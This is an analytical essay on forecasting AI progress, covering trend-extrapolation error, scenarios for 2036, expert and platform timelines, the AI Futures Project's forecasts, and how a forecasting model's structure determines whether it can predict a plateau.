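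Jing Meng and colleagues made the best direct comparison of expert and model forecasts in 2021, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They collected earlier surveys in which experts had estimated the future costs of energy technologies such as solar panels and wind turbines, and produced forecasts from trend models using only the data available before the date in question. When they compared both with the costs observed in 2019, the models were more accurate overall. The experts also gave narrower ranges than the models for 2030 costs, so they seem to have been more confident.

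For almost every technology, costs fell further than either the experts or the models had predicted. Meng and colleagues think this was because government policy and growing markets had changed the industry in ways that the older data didn't reflect. Extrapolating a trend can't predict such a change, and in this case the experts failed to predict it too.

The two laws usually give similar forecasts. An earlier comparison, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), found that Wright's law did best, with Moore's law not far behind. The forecasts are similar partly because, if total production grows at a steady rate $g$, Wright's law implies that the logarithm of the cost falls by $\omega g$ a year, which is a straight line in time, as in Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that the data can distinguish the two laws only if production fluctuates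 a good deal.

The difference could matter a great deal for AI if demand stalls. Costs would keep falling if the cause is time and general research, but they would fall more slowly if the cause is companies producing and selling more. Use has grown so steadily that past prices can't show which explanation is right.

### How the error grows with lead time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. They tested forecasts on historical data for 53 technologies using a method called hindcasting. They fitted a trend to the data before a given past year, forecast the years after it, and compared the forecast with what happened. Their model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount $\mu$, the trend, plus a random shock with standard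 deviation $K$.

The error of a forecast then has two parts. Over a lead time of $\tau$ years the future shocks accumulate, and if they are independent their variances add up to $K^2\tau$. The forecaster also doesn't know the true trend and has to estimate it from $m$ years of data. The average of $m$ yearly changes has variance $K^2/m$, and an error in the slope grows in proportion to the lead time, so it contributes $K^2\tau^2/m$. Together,

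$$\text{variance} \approx K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

With long series the first part dominates. With short series the second does.

The price series for language models are short. Emberson and Roodman's data, for example, start in 2023. With four years of data, a ten-year forecast has a variance of $K^2(10 + 100/4) = 35K^2$, so its standard error is about $5.9K$. The standard error of a one-year forecast is $\sqrt{1.25}\,K$, or about $1.1K$. More than two thirds of the ten-year variance comes from not knowing the trend. Twenty years of data would reduce the ten-year standard error to about $3.9K$.

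Suppose $K$ is 0.5, an invented value but a moderate one for such a fast trend. The price in a typical year is then off the trend by a factor of about 1.6. One standard error is a factor of 1.75 for next year's price and a factor of 19 for the price in ten years. A forecaster who projects a millionfold fall over ten years should therefore allow for a fall of anywhere from about 50,000-fold to 20 million-fold, and the result would still be outside that range about a third of the time.

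This still understates the uncertainty, because four years of data are also too few to estimate $K$. When $K$ is estimated from the same four years, the error relative to the estimated $K$ follows a Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails and three times the variance. The standard error becomes about 10 times the estimated $K$, or a factor of roughly 170 if that estimate is 0.5. Farmer and Lafond also allow shocks to persist from one year to the next, which typically widens the range further.

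The formula accounts for errors in measuring the trend but assumes that the trend itself doesn't change after the forecast. Such a change can matter far more. If AI costs had been falling 13-fold a year and the rate dropped to threefold a year the day after the forecast, the price in ten years would be about 2.3 million times higher than projected, compared with a standard error of a factor of 19 or 170.

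Emberson and Roodman's data show that the cost of a given capability falls more slowly as the capability ages, so assuming a constant trend is doubtful for AI prices. The assumption is worse for model quality, because a plateau is a change of trend. Applying the same formula to the Epoch Capabilities Index would give a plausible-looking range for 2036, but the range would leave out the possibility of a plateau, which is what the forecaster most wants to know about.

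## What current forecasts say about the mid-2030s

Most forecasters of advanced AI predict when it will reach some level of ability, but few predict whether models will still be improving in the mid-2030s or how much the software and organisations around them will have changed by then. Describing four versions of 2036 helps to compare their views with the forecast of a plateau.

### Four versions of 2036

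| | Systems expand quickly | Systems expand slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier quality keeps rising | Agents run projects that take people years, and many firms have reorganised around them | Models are just as capable, but most firms use them only for work that an employee can check |
| Frontier quality levels off | Models from the late 2020s are very cheap and do much of the routine digital work | The same models do roughly what they did in the late 2020s |

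A slowdown belongs in the top row, because quality still rises. The figures below extend current trends and are only illustrations.

In the first scenario, model quality keeps rising and systems expand quickly. METR put the longest time horizon of any model at 16 hours or more in spring 2026. If that doubled every 14 months, half the long-run pace, it would reach about 5,000 hours by 2036, or two and a half years of full-time work. Anything the models of 2026 could do would cost almost nothing. A single graphics card would run a model about a year behind the frontier, which would be far better than any model of 2026. The AI Futures Project expects AI to reach at least this level well before 2036.

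If systems expand slowly while quality rises, the models and prices are similar but most organisations limit how they use the models. An insurer could buy a model that can run a two-year project but use it only to draft letters and settle small claims. It could run a good model on its own machines but might not have approved it for confidential records. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is closest to this, since they expect AI to change the economy over decades even if models improve rapidly.

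The bottom left of the grid is the forecast of a plateau with expanding systems. If the time horizon levelled off at twice its spring 2026 value, it would be about 32 hours, or four working days, though better harnesses could stretch this. If the plateau began soon, work at the level of the last frontier models could be thousands of times cheaper by 2036, and models on a single card would nearly match the frontier at reasoning. At the recent rate of adoption, about 90% of American firms would use AI. In the similar "Plateau" scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a shortage of data limits progress, and by 2027 attention has moved to smaller, cheaper models that run locally. The AI100 panel also expects smaller models to matter more, though it predicts a change of method rather than a plateau.

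A collapse in investment could stop progress in both models and the systems built around them. The surviving providers might raise token prices, and people who run models locally would depend on whatever open-weight models they had already downloaded. Firms would keep AI for coding, search and meeting notes but cancel more ambitious projects. The "Slow Burn" scenario in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* is the closest official description, although progress in that scenario slows rather than stops.

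The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) has a similar grid for 2030, with AI progress on one axis and how well workers are prepared for it on the other. Skills are only one part of a system, so a country could have a well-prepared workforce and still have its data locked in old software.

### Expert and platform forecasts of general AI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

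According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

Multiplying the experts' two answers gives a chance of general AI of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

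In late July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a weaker version of general AI. The median for the first general system was about 50 years away in 2020 and had moved to 2031 by the end of 2024, so most of the change came before the rapid gains of 2025 and 2026.

The definition explains part of the gap with LEAP. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the Metaculus definition requires robotics, which lags behind, but doesn't require the ability to complete long projects or produce new scientific insights. A system could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also choose to take part and seem unusually interested in AI. When 33 superforecasters considered the same definition in 2022, their median forecast was a 25% chance by 2048.

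### Why a late date is not a plateau forecast

A forecaster who expects steady progress can still give a late date for general AI if they think it requires much more capability than current models have. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and its growth at 15 points a year. At that pace the index would reach about 520 in 2050, so someone who thinks general AI requires 520 points would forecast 2050 even if they expected no slowdown. Another forecaster could expect general AI in 2029 and still expect a plateau in 2031.

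A demanding definition of general AI also makes the forecast date later. Under LEAP's definition, general AI has not arrived if models surpass professionals in every office job except one, though the economy may have changed enormously by then.

LEAP's experts do not expect AI to stall. On average, they give a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance of general AI by then, so most of the change the experts expect must come from systems that fall short of general AI.

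However, some of their answers imply a marked slowdown. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and gave even odds that it would reach 8 hours by 2030. That implies about 1.2 doublings in three or four years, or one every 29 to 39 months, compared with one every seven months in METR's long-run trend. The superforecasters' answers, 3.5 hours and 2028, imply a doubling every 10 to 20 months. Respondents may not have checked whether their answers were consistent. While the survey was still open, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to the forecasts for the end of 2026.

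Ord is more explicit about a slowdown. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work on AI and compute, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", though he did not say that growth would stop.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, believes large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. If he is right, language models may level off below that point. But he has co-founded a company to build a different kind of model, and if it succeeded, frontier quality would keep rising.

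### The AI Futures Project and its grading of AI 2027

The forecasts that imply the fastest change come from the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

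The group forecasts three milestones. An automated coder is AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is AI good enough at research that the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

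| Published | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder: median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder: median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher: 50% before 2029 |
| August 2026 | Brendan Halstead | Automated coder: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| November 2026 | All authors | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 |
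| November 2026 | All authors | Top-expert-dominating AI: 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The April dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the newest come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the August ones assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues hope this assumption turns out to be wrong, because they want an industry-wide pause.

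These dates have moved a great deal in both directions. Lifland's median for AI at the level of top experts moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November. Anyone who had planned around either date would have had to redo the plan a year later.

The group also compares the pace of actual progress with the scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The result depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

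Some predictions were much less accurate than the average. AI had sped up software work at AI companies far less than the scenario required, and the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects. Surveys also showed no rise in public attention to AI, which the group called its biggest predictive error.

At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This calculation assumes that events follow the scenario's path at a constant fraction of its speed, so it can push back the predicted date of an intelligence explosion but can never rule one out.

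### The evidence behind the November forecasts

The main reason for the sudden change in November was an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), quotes the main result as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. That gives the figure Lifland and colleagues use:

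$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

They calculate that this speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this speed-up was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. With 1.4 in the formula, the speed-up due to AI is only 1.3. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

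Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. *AI 2027* implied an 80% time horizon of around 11 hours by July 2026, far above the roughly 15 minutes on OpenAI's own research tasks. Naam adds that this internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than in the scenario or in extrapolations of METR's chart. Slow growth within one company's data is harder to dismiss than the gap, though researchers may be giving better models harder tasks.

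The two sets of findings can both be right, because Anthropic could be improving its benchmark scores twice as fast while models at OpenAI still need frequent help with messy research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

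### How a forecasting model's structure decides its answer

One of the AI Futures Project's methods extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If uplift is $u$ today, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of $U$, and the quantity $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$d \log_2 \frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo's estimates in August 2026 were $u = 2$, $U = 20$ and $d = 5$ months, which put the date about 21 months later, in spring 2028. If $d$ were 10 months, the date would move to early 2030. No choice of these three numbers produces a plateau, because the formula assumes that uplift keeps doubling.

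Extrapolating revenue can give even stranger results. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that frontier AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that growth rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output, around the end of 2031. The group gives this method some weight but prefers to extrapolate capabilities.

The newer version of the revenue method assumes that revenue grows tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. This lets the group include a slowdown in data-centre construction. But if the index stopped rising, the calculated revenue would stop growing too, even if millions of new customers arrived. The method therefore can't represent a plateau in model quality while the systems built around models keep growing.

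Uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates for an automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the group uses each measure to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, then uses the same model to calculate when developers will have that much. If the model is wrong about how fast effective compute grows, all three dates would shift together.

The OECD's scenarios for 2030 show the effect of structure most clearly. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, start from a time horizon that doubles every seven months and then multiply each doubling time by a constant $q$ to get the next one. The time needed for $n$ doublings is

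$$T_n = 7 \times \frac{1-q^n}{1-q} \text{ months}$$

In "Progress Slows", each doubling of the time horizon takes 30% longer than the last ($q = 1.3$). Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025, the horizon would double about seven times by the end of 2035, to nearly 300 hours. In "Progress Accelerates", each doubling takes 10% less time than the last ($q = 0.9$). The total time for any number of doublings, $T_n$, then stays below $7/0.1 = 70$ months, so the horizon would become infinite by mid-2031. Hobbs and colleagues avoid this by not extrapolating beyond one-month tasks, and they call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary.

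No value of $q$ makes the horizon level off, so for "Progress Stalls", Hobbs and colleagues assume that it stops at double its 2025 level, or about four hours for software tasks. They used information up to October 2025, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed that ceiling, with a horizon of about 12 hours. The horizon could still plateau later at a higher level.

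Ord shows that equations for self-improvement are just as sensitive. If capability $A$ grows at the rate $A^{1.1}$, it becomes infinite at a finite date. If it grows at the rate $A\log A$, it grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. Subtracting a small term proportional to $A^2$ from ordinary exponential growth produces a plateau. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which equation is chosen.

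Economic models that treat adoption separately work differently. In the simplest version, the yearly value of AI's work is

$$V = s \times v(Q)$$

where $s$ is the share of work that people do with AI and $v(Q)$ is the value AI would add if they used it for all work, given model quality $Q$. If $Q$ stops rising while $s$ grows from 6% to 40%, the value still rises almost sevenfold. Such a model can represent a plateau with expanding use, but the forecaster has to supply the plateau.

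| Method | Can quality level off? | Can systems or use grow separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated time horizon or uplift | No | No |
| S-curves, as in Ge and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Growth of inputs, as in Whitfill and colleagues | Only if compute stops growing | No |
| Expert panels | Yes, if the survey asks | Yes, if the survey asks |
| Economic models with separate adoption | Yes, by assumption | Yes |
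| Written scenarios | Yes, by assumption | Yes |

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP's first survey covered AI progress in general and its third covered adoption. However, separate medians for progress and adoption can't show how many panellists expect model quality to level off while use keeps spreading.

### Published probabilities of a plateau

None of these forecasters gives a probability that the quality of frontier models will level off by the early 2030s. The closest figures measure other things and cannot be compared with one another.

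Halstead's forecast gives an 80% chance that an automated coder will exist by January 2035, and so a 20% chance that none will. That 20% includes cases where progress is steady but too slow, and excludes any plateau that begins after an automated coder arrives. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. The LEAP experts give a 20% chance that most panellists won't agree before 2100 that general AI exists. Their forecast covers a period almost nine times as long and a much harder milestone.

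An early LEAP survey came closer by describing slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030, but respondents could not choose a plateau because even the slow version assumed considerable improvement. They were also asked to estimate what share of panellists would later pick each description, which is different from how likely each one is. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out, according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*.

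Hobbs and colleagues deliberately assign no probabilities. They conclude that the evidence is too weak to exclude any outcome for 2030, from a plateau near the 2025 level to systems that broadly surpass people. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress even to 2030. In one of the paper's variants, general progress stalls but developers still build more reliable agents, which is close to the bottom left of the grid. According to the OECD, the paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which also treats everything from a plateau to rapid acceleration as plausible.
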